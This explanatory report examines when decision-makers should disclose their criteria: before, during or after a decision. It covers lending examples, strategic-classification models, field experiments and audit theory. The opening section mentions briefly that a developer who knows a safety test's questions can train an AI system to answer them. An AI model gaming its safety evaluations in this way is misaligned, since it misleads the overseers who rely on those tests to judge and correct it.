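# When to disclose the criteria of an AI decision: before, during or after it is made

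## What does it mean to disclose criteria before, during or after a decision?

Lenders, universities, employers and tax authorities sort people by rules, and they increasingly leave this to software. The decision criteria are the factors that count, the weight of each factor and the cutoff between yes and no. Some bodies publish all their criteria, while others keep them secret, often arguing that people who knew the rules would game them. Most practical options fall between the two. A tax authority can hide its rule for picking audits this year and release it once the audits are over. A university can list what its admissions staff look at without giving the weights, and a bank can show its formula only to a regulator. The choice also comes up when an AI system is being assessed, since a developer who knows the questions in a safety test can train the system to answer them.

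In this report, the *decision-maker* is the body or system that applies the criteria, and the *decision subject* is the person, firm or AI system it assesses.

Suppose a lender wants to give $10,000 loans to people who will repay them. It can't observe future repayment, so it scores applicants on what it can observe. An applicant earns 2 points for each of her last 24 monthly bills that she paid on time, 30 points if her credit card balance is below 30% of its limit on the day the lender checks, and 1 point for each year at her current address, up to 10. The lender approves anyone with at least 70 points. The point rules and the cutoff are its criteria. One applicant paid 18 bills on time, has a nearly full card and moved in four years ago, so she has 36 + 0 + 4 = 40 points.

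Her card balance is a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for the quality the lender cares about. Proxies vary in how closely they match that quality. NYU Law's *Inner Workings* describes a loose one in hiring, where a software company treats subscriptions to computer magazines as a sign of job skills. Cofone and Strandburg point out in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that one decision can involve several layers of proxies. The lender's database may be wrong about which bills the applicant paid. A formula that software has fitted to past borrowers only estimates how she will behave. The outcome it predicts, such as a missed payment within two years, may itself be a rough substitute for what the lender wants to know.

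Suppose the applicant learns the formula. She borrows from her brother for a week to pay down the card, then runs the balance up again to repay him once the lender has looked. She now has 70 points but is exactly as likely to default as before. This is *gaming*, because she changed the proxy without gaining any of the quality it is meant to measure. If she instead spends a year paying off the card from her wages, she also reaches 70 points, but she has become a safer borrower, which is *improvement*. An applicant with 68 points can also cross the cutoff by correcting a payment wrongly recorded as late. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) excludes both improvement and error correction from its definition of gaming. A change in applicants' behaviour after a lender publishes its formula therefore does not by itself show harm.

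### One application along a timeline

The lender designs its rule before anyone applies. If it publishes a draft then, the applicant can object to the rule itself, for instance because giving points for years at one address puts renters at a disadvantage. The lender can also make a *commitment*, which means fixing the criteria so that someone could detect a later change. It can do this by publishing the criteria or by leaving a dated copy with an outside auditor, although the applicant learns nothing from the auditor's copy.

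For the next two years, the applicant either pays her bills or misses them. *Advance disclosure* means disclosing the criteria while she can still change what she does or reports. It is most useful to her at the start of this period, when she still has 24 bills to pay.

Then she reports her information by filling in the form. She can no longer change how she paid her bills, but she can still change her card balance for a week, and her answers. Under this formula, a lender that reveals its criteria only at this stage gives her little chance to improve and many ways to game the decision. An instruction to publish the criteria is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when.

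Next the lender deliberates. A program can add up the points in less than a second, but a borderline file may go to a loan officer. Disclosure during the decision could mean telling an applicant that her file has 68 points so far and one bill marked late, so that she can send the receipt. It could also mean showing her the officer's notes. A lender that practises *closed deliberation* keeps the weighing of her case secret while it is under way, even if the formula is on the lender's website.

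After the lender decides, it may explain its decision. This *disclosure after the decision* comes too late for the applicant to get this loan by behaving differently, but she can still check whether the lender had its facts right, ask for a review, complain to a regulator or plan a second application.

If a lender keeps the same formula, the explanation it gives one applicant after a decision also works as advance disclosure for the next, provided the applicants talk to each other or a website collects refusal letters. Disclosure after a decision therefore also informs later applicants before theirs, unless the criteria change between rounds, the decision is a one-off, or the subjects cannot share what they learn.

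### What the lender can reveal, and to whom

"The criteria" are several pieces of information, and they differ a good deal in what an applicant can do with them.

| What the lender reveals | In the loan example | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The score predicts a missed payment within two years | Argue that the lender is predicting the wrong thing |
| List of factors | Bills, card balance, years at address | Check her records; guess what to change |
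| Weights | 2 points a bill, 30 for the balance, 1 a year | Work out which change earns the most |
| Cutoff | 70 points | Work out how much change is enough, and stop there |
| Code | The program that fetches the data and adds the points | With expert help, find bugs, and also find the day on which the lender reads the balance |
| Error rates | How often the rule approves people who default and refuses people who would have repaid, for each group | Judge whether the rule works, and for whom |

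She could use almost nothing in the first and last rows to game the decision. Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers should generally disclose the outcome they predict, because the subject has no control over which outcome they choose. Their example is a parole system that predicts rearrest when the real concern is violent crime. Disclosing that mismatch lets the public debate it without letting a prisoner exploit it. To game the prediction, he would need to know which features count and something about how the formula combines them.

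In their later article, Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers should first have to disclose their error rates and how outcomes are distributed across groups. If those figures looked bad, they would have to disclose more detail in stages. This is difficult in lending, because a lender sees whether the people it approved repay but not whether the people it refused would have, so it can only estimate how many it wrongly refused. Cofone and Strandburg anticipate missing data of this kind. They would require decision-makers to estimate the rates and publish their method, and they treat a failure to produce any figures as itself a warning sign.

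Any of these items can go to the applicant, the public, a regulator, an outside auditor or a court. These audiences overlap, because applicants and rival lenders can read whatever is disclosed to the public. An intermediary can limit who sees the details. An auditor can inspect the full formula and publish only a verdict, and a judge can examine it in private or restrict it to the lawyers and experts in a case. Cofone and Strandburg concede that every such intermediary has its own interests, and they single out the question of who funds the auditor. An auditor may discover that the formula treats renters badly, but is unlikely to notice a mistake that an applicant would spot in her own record, such as a March bill wrongly marked as late.

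### Explaining the system and explaining the case

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017), a paper on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, distinguishes between the timing of an explanation and its content, which people often conflate. An explanation can come before the decision (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). It can cover how the system works in general, including its logic, purpose and likely consequences, or the reasons and individual circumstances that produced a specific decision.

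They argue that only three of the four combinations are possible. Before a decision, the lender can describe only the system, because there is no decision yet to explain. Afterwards it can describe both the system and the decision. In their example of credit scoring, a company can tell someone beforehand what kinds of data it considers and how lenders use the score. Afterwards it can also give the person their score, the data behind it and how much each item counted.

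Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that the missing combination exists too. Most machine-learning models are deterministic once built, so the same inputs always give the same output. A person who has the whole model and her own data can therefore run her case before the lender does. The applicant in the invented example can add up 36, 0 and 4 and know that she will fall 30 points short, and why. Wachter and colleagues had already granted the point for simple or linear models that a company discloses in full, so the disagreement is about complex ones. Selbst and Powles hold that complexity does not change the argument. A model may be too complex for anyone to explain, but if someone can explain the system, that explanation plus the input data also explains the case.

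The reply seems logically sound, but it works only if a great deal is disclosed. Companies rarely hand over the whole model, and Selbst and Powles note that trade secrecy could get in the way. An applicant who has only the list of factors knows that her card balance matters, but not whether it will lead to a refusal. For her, disclosure before the decision differs from disclosure after it. The two also differ wherever a loan officer uses judgment or the output is partly random. Selbst and Powles set random outputs aside as untypical in 2017, but the language models that now write some assessments usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same file can get different verdicts on different runs.

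They also note in their reply that a lender can run an applicant's data through its model, look at the result and explain it to her before issuing any decision. Disclosure "during" a decision therefore has a definite place even in a fully automated process. They propose judging an explanation by whether it lets the person do something, such as contest the outcome. A notice that the lender "considers bills, balances and addresses" fails this test. They call an explanation that merely makes people feel less powerless an "autonomy placebo".

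### Rules for behaving and rules for judging

Whether a lender loses anything when applicants learn a rule depends partly on whom the rule was for. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham observed that "Let no man steal" is addressed to everyone, while an order to hang convicted thieves is addressed to the judge. He thought the second implied the first, because people who hear what the judge must do will work out how to behave. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished *conduct rules*, which tell people how to act, from *decision rules*, which tell officials how to judge them, and argued that the two can be separate.

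Dan-Cohen's thought experiment puts the general public in one soundproof chamber and all officials in another. Lawmakers send each chamber its own messages, and neither group can hear the other's. He applies this to duress, the defence of someone who commits a crime under threat. Deterrence seems to require that the law refuse the excuse, since the temptation to commit the crime is strongest under threat. Fairness seems to require that judges accept it, because they might have given in as well. With separate chambers, lawmakers can do both by telling the public only that the act is a crime and telling judges not to punish people who acted under duress. Dan-Cohen concludes that the dilemma arises in the real world because people overhear the decision rule meant for judges and adjust their behaviour, which he calls a conduct side effect.

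In real societies, the audiences for legal messages are only partly separated. Some messages reach lawyers more easily than anyone else, and Dan-Cohen calls using this difference "selective transmission". Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), an online guide to legal ideas, describes how a court might do it. The court could declare in plain words that ignorance of the law is no excuse, and then excuse an ignorant defendant in technical language about the mental element of the crime.

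The loan contains both types of rule. "State your income truthfully" is a conduct rule. "Ask for payslips only when the stated income is above $60,000" is a decision rule, and an applicant who learns of it knows they can falsely claim $59,000 without being asked for payslips. Points for paying bills on time can serve as both, and the lender loses nothing if applicants take them as advice. Points for a low card balance are more awkward, because applicants who hear of them may lower their balance only for the day it is checked. To sort its criteria, a lender could consider what would happen if every applicant treated a given criterion as an instruction.

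Duress, however, is a favorable example for secrecy because the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one, and as Dan-Cohen remarks, nobody is likely to complain about missing an expected punishment. A lender whose hidden cutoff is stricter than its published advice disappoints people who relied on that advice. Dan-Cohen also doubted that the decision rules could stay hidden even in the imaginary world, since the public might guess them from the pattern of outcomes. He judged selective transmission compatible with the rule of law but thought that serious moral dilemmas remained.

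### Five aims that compete

Secrecy both helps and harms accuracy, the first aim. It prevents the one-week loan from the brother, but it also takes away a reason for the applicant to pay off the card for good and makes wrong records harder to catch. Fair notice requires that people learn what counts while they can still act on it, which only advance disclosure allows.

Accountability means that someone outside the lender can find out whether its rule is any good. Cofone and Strandburg emphasize this aim most, because secrecy that prevents gaming can also hide a cheaply made or biased rule, which gives decision-makers a motive to exaggerate the risk of gaming. An auditor can check the rule before, during or after a decision without the applicant learning anything. To contest a decision, however, the applicant needs the specific reasons for it, either during the decision or soon after.

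People may deliberate less candidly if they expect others to see their deliberations. A loan officer who expects the applicant to read every note may write fewer frank ones, and a committee that expects an audience may have its real discussion elsewhere.

A refusal letter can serve one of these aims while undermining another. If it gives the 30% threshold and the date the lender checked the balance, the applicant can check both and challenge a mistake. But her cousin, who plans to apply in the spring, can use the same letter to time a one-week loan so that the balance meets the threshold when the lender checks it.

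## What do people do when they know the criteria in advance?

The cousin in the loan example will time a one-week loan only if arranging it costs her less than approval is worth to her. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this comparison. Its first example is school admissions. Pupils from homes with many books tend to do well, so a school could usefully count books when it selects pupils. But once parents know this, they can buy "an attic full of unread books".

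The model is a game between a decision-maker, called Jury, and a decision subject, called Contestant:

1. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects any set of features an applicant might show.
2. Contestant reads the rule and may change his features. Each change has a cost, which both players know.
3. Jury applies the rule to the changed features. It succeeds if its verdict is the one that Contestant's original features deserved.

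Contestant looks for the set of features that the rule would accept and that takes the least effort to reach, and switches to it if acceptance is worth more than the effort. Jury can work this out beforehand, so it chooses the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded. This is a Stackelberg game, the economists' term for a game in which one side commits first, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes it as the common way to formulate the problem. Contestant's changes never make him more deserving, so all of them count as gaming.

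### Moving the cutoff

Suppose a scholarship fund scores applicants from 0 to 100 and wants those whose honest score is 60 or more. There is one applicant at each whole-number score. Each applicant values a scholarship at 10 and loses 1 for each extra point they fake.

If nobody responded to the rule, the fund would make no mistakes with a cutoff of 60. Once it publishes the cutoff, an applicant with 55 points can spend 5 to reach 60 and win a scholarship worth 10, so she does. An applicant with 50 points would have to spend 10, exactly what the scholarship is worth, and we can assume he does so too. Everyone with 50 points or more now reaches 60, and the fund gives scholarships to ten people it didn't want.

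The fund can anticipate this and set the cutoff at 70. An applicant with 59 points would have to fake 11, and the scholarship isn't worth that much effort to her. Faking up to 10 points is still worthwhile, so everyone with 60 or more can reach the cutoff. The fund again selects the group it wanted, but qualified applicants with 60 to 69 points now have to fake points to get in.

| Published cutoff | Who reaches it | Unqualified people approved | Total cost to qualified people |
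|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Everyone from 50 up | 10 | 0 |
| 65 | Everyone from 55 up | 5 | 15 |
| 70 | Everyone from 60 up | 0 | 55 |

Hardt and colleagues assume that someone who would only break even does nothing. Under that assumption the right cutoff is 69, and little else changes. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example in which moving a cutoff from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy.

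Even when applicants have many features, a single shifted cutoff can still be the best response to gaming. Hardt and colleagues prove this for cases where each set of features has its own cost and changing from one to another costs the difference, as when a family with 50 books buys 50 more. They also give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal cutoff from past examples. For arbitrary costs, they show that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, they had to estimate what each change would cost a spammer.

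They wanted a rule that works in public because they doubted it would stay secret. Rules leak, and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. A decision-maker could also hide the rule or check people at random, but the standard model leaves out both options because, as *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out, it assumes that subjects know the rule exactly.

### Who pays for the higher cutoff

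At a cutoff of 70, an applicant whose honest score is 60 pays 10 for a scholarship worth 10, so she is no better off than if the fund had refused her. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the *social burden* as the least that each qualified person would have to spend to get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. In the scholarship example, 41 applicants are qualified and the burden is 55/41, or about 1.3 each, but ten of them bear the whole cost.

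Milli and colleagues prove that the problem is general, provided that a better-looking set of features is always harder to reach. If a decision-maker becomes more accurate by raising its cutoff above the one it would use if people didn't change their features in response, the social burden must rise too. Earlier work had mostly looked for the most accurate cutoff, which is also the most burdensome one worth considering. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against social burden and often choosing a cutoff somewhere in between. The table shows why this can be attractive. Moving from 60 to 65 removes half of the fund's mistakes and adds 15 to the burden on qualified people, while removing the other half adds another 40.

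The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose some applicants have to pay 2 for each point, so they can afford only five. At a cutoff of 70, qualified applicants in this group with honest scores of 60 to 64 drop out. Those with 65 to 69 pay twice as much as other applicants with the same score. A cutoff that is perfectly accurate for one group therefore misclassifies some people in the other. Milli and colleagues give the example of a company that looks for social media influencers, where wealthy people can buy followers.

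A group can also lose out because its qualified members start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the cutoff to deter gaming would therefore hurt creditworthy black borrowers more. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the researchers assumed a range of values for how hard it is to raise a score.

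They also suggest that a decision-maker start with the lower cutoff and raise it gradually as knowledge of the rule spreads. People take time to master a new rule. Self-published romance authors, for instance, used private chat groups to swap advice on gaming Amazon's recommendations. Starting lower would spare qualified people some of the burden in the early rounds.

### Which criteria people can exploit

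The scholarship applicants can fake any point, and faking never makes them better students, but many real criteria don't work this way. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that a model of strategic response suits ongoing choices, such as paying taxes, but not facts that are already fixed, such as a criminal record.

Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, disclosure does harm only if the proxy does not closely track the criterion that would ideally decide the case, the subject can easily alter the proxy, and altering it leads to a mistaken decision.

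Paying debts on time is a fairly close proxy for repaying a new loan. An applicant can change her payment record, but only by making real payments over months. That would make her a better borrower, so approving her would probably not be a mistake. Cofone and Strandburg compare disclosure in this case to "a tutorial in good financial behaviour".

An airport might search passengers who bought their tickets at the last minute with cash, as a proxy for drug smuggling. The link is loose, since many innocent people buy tickets this way. A smuggler who learns of the rule can book two weeks ahead with a credit card, and the airport would then wrongly let him through with the drugs. Whether disclosure does much harm depends on what smugglers give up by changing how they buy tickets. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that smugglers presumably have reasons for paying late and in cash, such as leaving fewer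 records. If those reasons matter enough, some smugglers will keep buying tickets this way even when they know the rule.

The effect of disclosing a proxy depends on both the proxy and the decision it is used for. Many employers also check applicants' credit reports, and Cofone and Strandburg note that there is little evidence that credit status predicts how productive an employee will be. An applicant who pays off her debts to impress an employer may become a better borrower without becoming a better worker. An employer who prefers tall people for stocking shelves can disclose this without any risk of gaming, because applicants can't change their height. Disclosure also lets a short applicant point out that she would be quicker with the lower shelves.

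Cofone and Strandburg conclude that harmful gaming is possible in only a narrow range of cases. One of their reasons is that modern scoring software combines many features in complicated ways, so a person would have to change several at once and know how they interact. This is plausible, but they support it only with theory and examples. The difficulty also depends on what the subject receives, because a calculator that shows the score for any combination of features would let her find changes that raise her score without knowing how the features interact.

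### Publishing a rule to steer effort

A decision-maker can even gain from disclosure. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that pays a fixed wage and wants to hire only talented people, whom it can't recognise directly. The firm sees two features of each applicant. One is education, which makes any worker more productive and which talented people can acquire more easily. The other, such as wearing glasses, has no effect on the work but is more common among talented people. Anyone can easily put on a pair of glasses, but while the rule is secret, applicants don't know that glasses count.

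An invented example shows how the firm can gain. Fifty talented people and 50 others apply for a job that pays 10. A talented worker produces 16 and any other worker produces nothing, but a degree adds 4 to either worker's output. The degree costs a talented person 5 and anyone else 12. Forty of the talented applicants and 10 of the others wear glasses.

Suppose the firm keeps its rule secret and hires the 50 people with glasses, none of whom has a degree. They produce 640 and cost 500 in wages, which leaves a profit of 140. A talented applicant already has an 80% chance of getting the job. A degree could raise this to 100% at most, which is worth 2 to her, so she doesn't spend 5 on it.

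When the firm publishes the rule, everyone puts on glasses, so glasses no longer give the firm any information about applicants. An applicant without a degree would now produce 8 on average, which is less than the wage, so the firm hires only people with degrees. Talented applicants pay 5 for a degree. The others don't get one, because it would cost them more than the job pays. The firm hires 50 talented graduates who produce 20 each, and its profit rises to 500.

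All the applicants do worse when the firm publishes its criteria. Talented ones used to have an 80% chance of earning 10, worth 8 on average. Now they are sure to earn 10 but spend 5 to get it, which leaves them 5. The others used to have a 20% chance, worth 2, and now have no chance. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers to publish, applicants would prefer secrecy, and vice versa.

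Both sides can gain if education costs a moderate amount and talented people have only a small advantage in getting it. Everyone then gets educated, and the firm hires them all. The firm can no longer tell who is talented, but it still gains if education raises productivity enough.

Wang and colleagues show that a firm can have more to gain from publishing its criteria when its hidden feature predicts talent well, because a good hidden predictor lets talented people skip the education. In the loan example, the card balance on the day of the check resembles the glasses, and two years of paid bills resemble the degree. If the lender published its formula, the balance would soon be useless as a signal, and safe borrowers would have to stand out by paying their bills. This helps the lender only if paying bills makes people safer borrowers and is easier for those who were already safe. If every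 feature in the formula were like the glasses, publishing it would make it stop working.

### Phone users in Nairobi

These models assume that people understand the rule and respond in the way that benefits them most. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people depart substantially from this assumption. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018) measured what people do in a field experiment in Kenya. Many lenders there set credit limits by analysing how applicants use their phones, so borrowers have a reason to learn the criteria. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day.

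The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and asked them to keep an app on their phones for about 16 weeks. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to how it classified them. One offer paid up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, a little under $10 at the time, if the app predicted that the user had a high income. Making more calls for a week doesn't raise a person's income, so any change in behaviour was gaming.

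In some weeks the app only recorded ordinary phone use. In others it paid people to change a single habit, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call, which let the researchers estimate how hard each habit was to fake. Texts were easier to fake than calls. Each cent of reward raised the number of texts people sent about 49 times as much as it raised the number of people they called during working hours. Complex measures, such as how much the length of someone's calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages, which fits Cofone and Strandburg's view of complexity. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

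A higher cutoff can't correct for this variation. If everyone could fake the same number of points, the decision-maker could raise the cutoff by that number. But when some people can fake more than others, a high score may mean either that someone is qualified or that she is good at faking.

The researchers then compared two kinds of rule. They fitted the first, a standard rule, to behaviour in the ordinary weeks. For the second, which they call "strategy-robust", they predicted how people would respond to each possible set of weights and chose the weights that would work best after that response. In their model, the amount a typical person changes a habit equals the reward per action divided by the cost of faking it. The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made and took away 0.395 cents for each text sent. Given the estimated costs, a typical person would make about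 one more call a week and send 11 fewer texts. The robust rule cut the penalty per text to 0.107 cents and kept most of the reward for calls.

In the last stage, they randomly assigned people to one of the rules and either kept its details secret or revealed them. When the details were revealed, people saw the weights and had a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical error in dollars, the gap between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid based on their true characteristics.

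| What the app tried to guess | Rule | Error with the rule secret | Error with the rule shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Standard | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| Income | Robust | 3.53 | 3.48 |
| Income and intelligence together | Standard | 4.22 | 4.36 |
| Income and intelligence together | Robust | 4.22 | 4.19 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by about 3% for income and intelligence together, while the robust rule did no worse when it was public. When the researchers included everything else the app tried to guess, transparency worsened the standard rule by 17% and the robust rule by 6%. The most important figure for a decision-maker is the loss in performance from replacing a secret standard rule with a public robust one, which Björkegren and colleagues estimate at less than 8%.

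The samples were small, and the income results for people who were shown the rule come from 90 person-weeks under the standard rule and 74 under the robust one. The rules were also weak to begin with, since ordinary phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence. A lender with a more accurate formula and larger sums at stake might lose more.

People who knew only that the app was looking for high earners made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes could easily be due to chance. People who saw the weights made about 14 more calls a week, but this result is only weakly significant. It seems that people needed the weights to game the rule, and that knowing its purpose helped them little.

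The researchers also asked 171 people, from academics to online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of faking each habit, and they generally thought habits were easier to fake than they were. A decision-maker who fears gaming may be making the same mistake, and could run a small trial before keeping the criteria secret.

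### When people learn only how the system works

Organisations that explain their systems often describe them in general terms and give no weights. Hagenbach and Salas (2025), in *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms*, tested whether this kind of explanation helps people act in their own interest. The 970 American participants answered six yes-or-no style questions on subjects such as their marital status, favourite ice cream and views on nuclear power. They then tried to stop an algorithm from guessing one of their answers. They could hide any of the six but couldn't lie.

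Participants began each round with £3.20. Hiding an answer cost £0.20, and the higher the probability the algorithm gave to the true answer, the more the participant lost, up to £2. Someone who hid only her favourite ice cream, and left the algorithm giving the true answer a 50% probability, kept £2. If she revealed everything, that probability would be close to 100% and she would keep about £1.20.

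The best strategy depended on how answers were correlated in the algorithm's training data, which came from about 500 other people. Answers about ice cream and time spent listening to music were unrelated to any others, so participants needed to hide only those answers. Being married was correlated with having children, so a married parent had to hide both. An unmarried parent did better to reveal that she had children, because the algorithm would then wrongly guess that she was married.

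All participants knew that the algorithm would use the answers they revealed. Half of them also learned that it had been trained on other people's answers and relied on correlations between them. Hagenbach and Salas had predicted that this would help.

| Answer to protect | Best strategy, without the explanation | Best strategy, with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite ice cream | 50.1% | 36.5% |
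| Time spent on music | 42.6% | 31.6% |
| Marital status | 34.4% | 32.1% |
| View on nuclear power | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| All four | 37.3% | 30.8% |

The explanation made people play worse overall. They looked for connections that didn't exist and paid to hide harmless answers. The explanation used a possible link between gender and music as its example, which may have caused part of the fall for music. But the fall for ice cream was larger, and the explanation gave no hint about ice cream. The explanation made no significant difference for marital status, probably because about 80% of participants spotted the link with children anyway.

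Nuclear power was the only case where people learned something useful. Men were more likely to favour it, and the share of participants who recognised the link with gender rose from 21% to 32%. More of them then hid their gender. This was the right choice for men in favour and women against, who fit the pattern, but the wrong one for women in favour and men against, whose gender would have led the algorithm to guess wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

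This was a game about hiding personal facts, so it doesn't directly show how people would respond to a lender or an employer. It does show that someone can understand how a system works in general and still not know what to do in their own case. Participants who had taken a statistics course chose the best strategy about 5 percentage points more often than the others, and people improved by about 2 points each round even without feedback. The session took less than nine minutes on average, whereas parents choosing a school have months to study the rules and can ask other parents what worked.

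## When does hiding the criteria improve decisions, and when does it backfire?

A tax authority that can check only a few items on each return has to decide whether to tell taxpayers which ones. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) showed that keeping them secret can lead to more cheating, even though taxpayers who know which items will be checked can cheat on all the others.

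### Few auditors or many

A tax return has Z items, and the authority can check G of them. Cheating on an item saves the taxpayer V. If an auditor catches her, she pays K, which includes the tax she owed, so K is larger than V. She knows all four numbers.

If the authority announces which G items it will check, she reports those honestly, because cheating on them would save her V but certainly cost her K. She cheats on the other Z − G items.

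If the authority picks the items at random and keeps its choice secret, each item has a G/Z chance of being checked. Cheating on an item saves her V but carries an expected penalty of KG/Z. Every item looks the same to her, so she cheats on all of them if KG/Z is below V and on none if it is above V. Announcing the items therefore deters more cheating when KG/Z < V < K, and secrecy deters more when KG/Z > V. The threshold is G = VZ/K.

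Suppose there are 100 items, cheating on one saves 1 and the fine is 5. The dividing line is then 20 checks.

| Items checked | Average fine per item if secret | Honest items if secret | Honest items if announced | Revenue if secret | Revenue if announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |

With 10 secret checks, the taxpayer cheats on everything, but the auditors catch her on 10 items and collect 50. If they had announced the items, she would have paid 10 in tax and evaded the other 90. Secrecy raises five times as much money but does not deter her from cheating. Lazear compares this to setting a trap, though he points out that the taxpayer knows the odds and chooses to gamble. A treasury might accept this outcome, but a police force that wants safe roads would not, so the case for secrecy depends partly on the decision-maker's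 goal.

The authority can also announce a longer list of items and check a random selection of them. If it lists 49 items and checks 10, the average fine for cheating on a listed item is 50/49, just over 1, so the taxpayer reports all 49 honestly. She reports only 10 honestly when she knows exactly which items the auditors will check, and none when she knows nothing about what they will check. The California Highway Patrol did something similar on the July 4 weekend of 2004. It announced on television that it would look for drunk drivers along the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and Nevada, but drivers still didn't know where on that road the patrols were.

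### Hard and easy material

Lazear was mainly interested in school tests, where items of knowledge replace items on a tax return. V is now the effort of learning an item, and K is what a student loses by getting a question on it wrong. Effort varies between items and between students. In one of his examples, a test has 10 questions on a syllabus of 100 items, K is 0.5 and V lies between 0 and 1.

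By Lazear's numbers, if most of the material is hard, students learn 2.5 items on average when the teacher announces the questions and 0.25 when she doesn't. If most of it is easy, they learn 7.5 items when she announces the questions and 9.75 when she keeps them secret. Lazear uses this difference to explain why primary-school teachers hand out the ten words for Friday's spelling test, while graduate instructors may announce only the general subject of an exam.

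These results assume that the penalty is fixed. If the tax authority in the first example could raise the fine above 10, ten secret checks would be enough to deter all cheating. But as Lazear notes, higher stakes also give people more reason to find out what the test will cover. He cites the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who found a test that always asked about regular polygons and never about irregular ones. Teachers who notice such a pattern can prepare students as if the examiners had announced the questions. Lazear's paper is theoretical, but researchers have since tested his reasoning in Italy.

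### Making people cover everything

The idea of using unpredictability to spread people's effort is much older. In 1830, Bentham argued that civil service candidates should not know which part of a subject the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, quote his reason: "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

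The rating of English hospitals prompted a modern version of this argument. From 2001, the National Health Service (NHS) rated each of its organisations from zero to three stars. In the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities and main targets but not exactly how the assessors would judge them. A new regulator then published lists of targets during the year, and some people wanted the full formula before each year began. In *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, Bevan and Hood (2004) instead proposed making the weights of NHS targets unpredictable, starting with waiting times. They retold a story, possibly invented, about a Soviet factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. If the manager hadn't known whether the planners would count tonnes or nails, he would have had a reason to aim for both.

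They wanted only limited randomness. An organisation that knows when inspectors are coming may review itself carefully first, and a manager who can't predict anything may stop planning and treat the assessment as a lottery.

Two years later, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reported that performance on the main targets had improved greatly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In the year to March 2000, one of 17 ambulance services reached at least 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and five years later 14 did. The Welsh ambulance service had the same target but no star ratings, and its rate stayed at about 50%.

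Some services met their targets at patients' expense. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, an estimated 25 or more patients lost their vision over two years. Bevan and Hood again called for more uncertainty, along with independent audits of the data. The Bristol case shows that managers can neglect important work when they know it won't count. But Bevan and Hood did not compare predictable and unpredictable ratings, so their figures can't show whether uncertainty would have prevented the gaming while keeping the improvements.

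### Uncertain weights and cautious people

Ederer and colleagues worked out when this kind of uncertainty should help. In their model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks and to balance that effort between them. The worker finds one task easier, but only she knows which. If the employer pays the same published rate for both, she puts all her effort into the easier one.

If the employer offered her a choice between two pay formulas, each with a higher rate for a different task, she would do better to pick the one that pays more for the task she already prefers. The employer would want her to pick the other, which rewards her harder task. Ederer and colleagues prove that if pay must rise in a straight line with results, no menu of published formulas can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

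Instead, the employer can write two formulas, one favouring each task, and choose between them at random after the worker has done the work. Suppose she has 10 hours, and a unit of the easy task takes her 1 hour while a unit of the hard task takes 1.25. The employer will flip a coin to decide which task to pay for, at $100 a unit. If she does only the easy task, she gets either $1,000 or nothing, which is $500 on average. If she does 4.4 units of each, she gets about $440 however the coin lands. A cautious worker may well prefer the certain $440.

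If a unit of the hard task took her 3 hours, an even split would guarantee her only $250, and she would be more likely to gamble. This is the lottery-playing Bevan and Hood feared. The coin also makes the job less attractive, because she bears more risk or earns less on average, so the employer has to pay her more.

According to Ederer and colleagues, the employer does better with a transparent formula in any of these situations:

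- It knows which task she finds easier, so it can simply pay more for the other one.
- She finds both tasks equally easy, so equal rates already leave her willing to balance them.
- She isn't cautious enough for the coin to make her work on both.
- The employer cares less about balance than she cares about avoiding the harder task.

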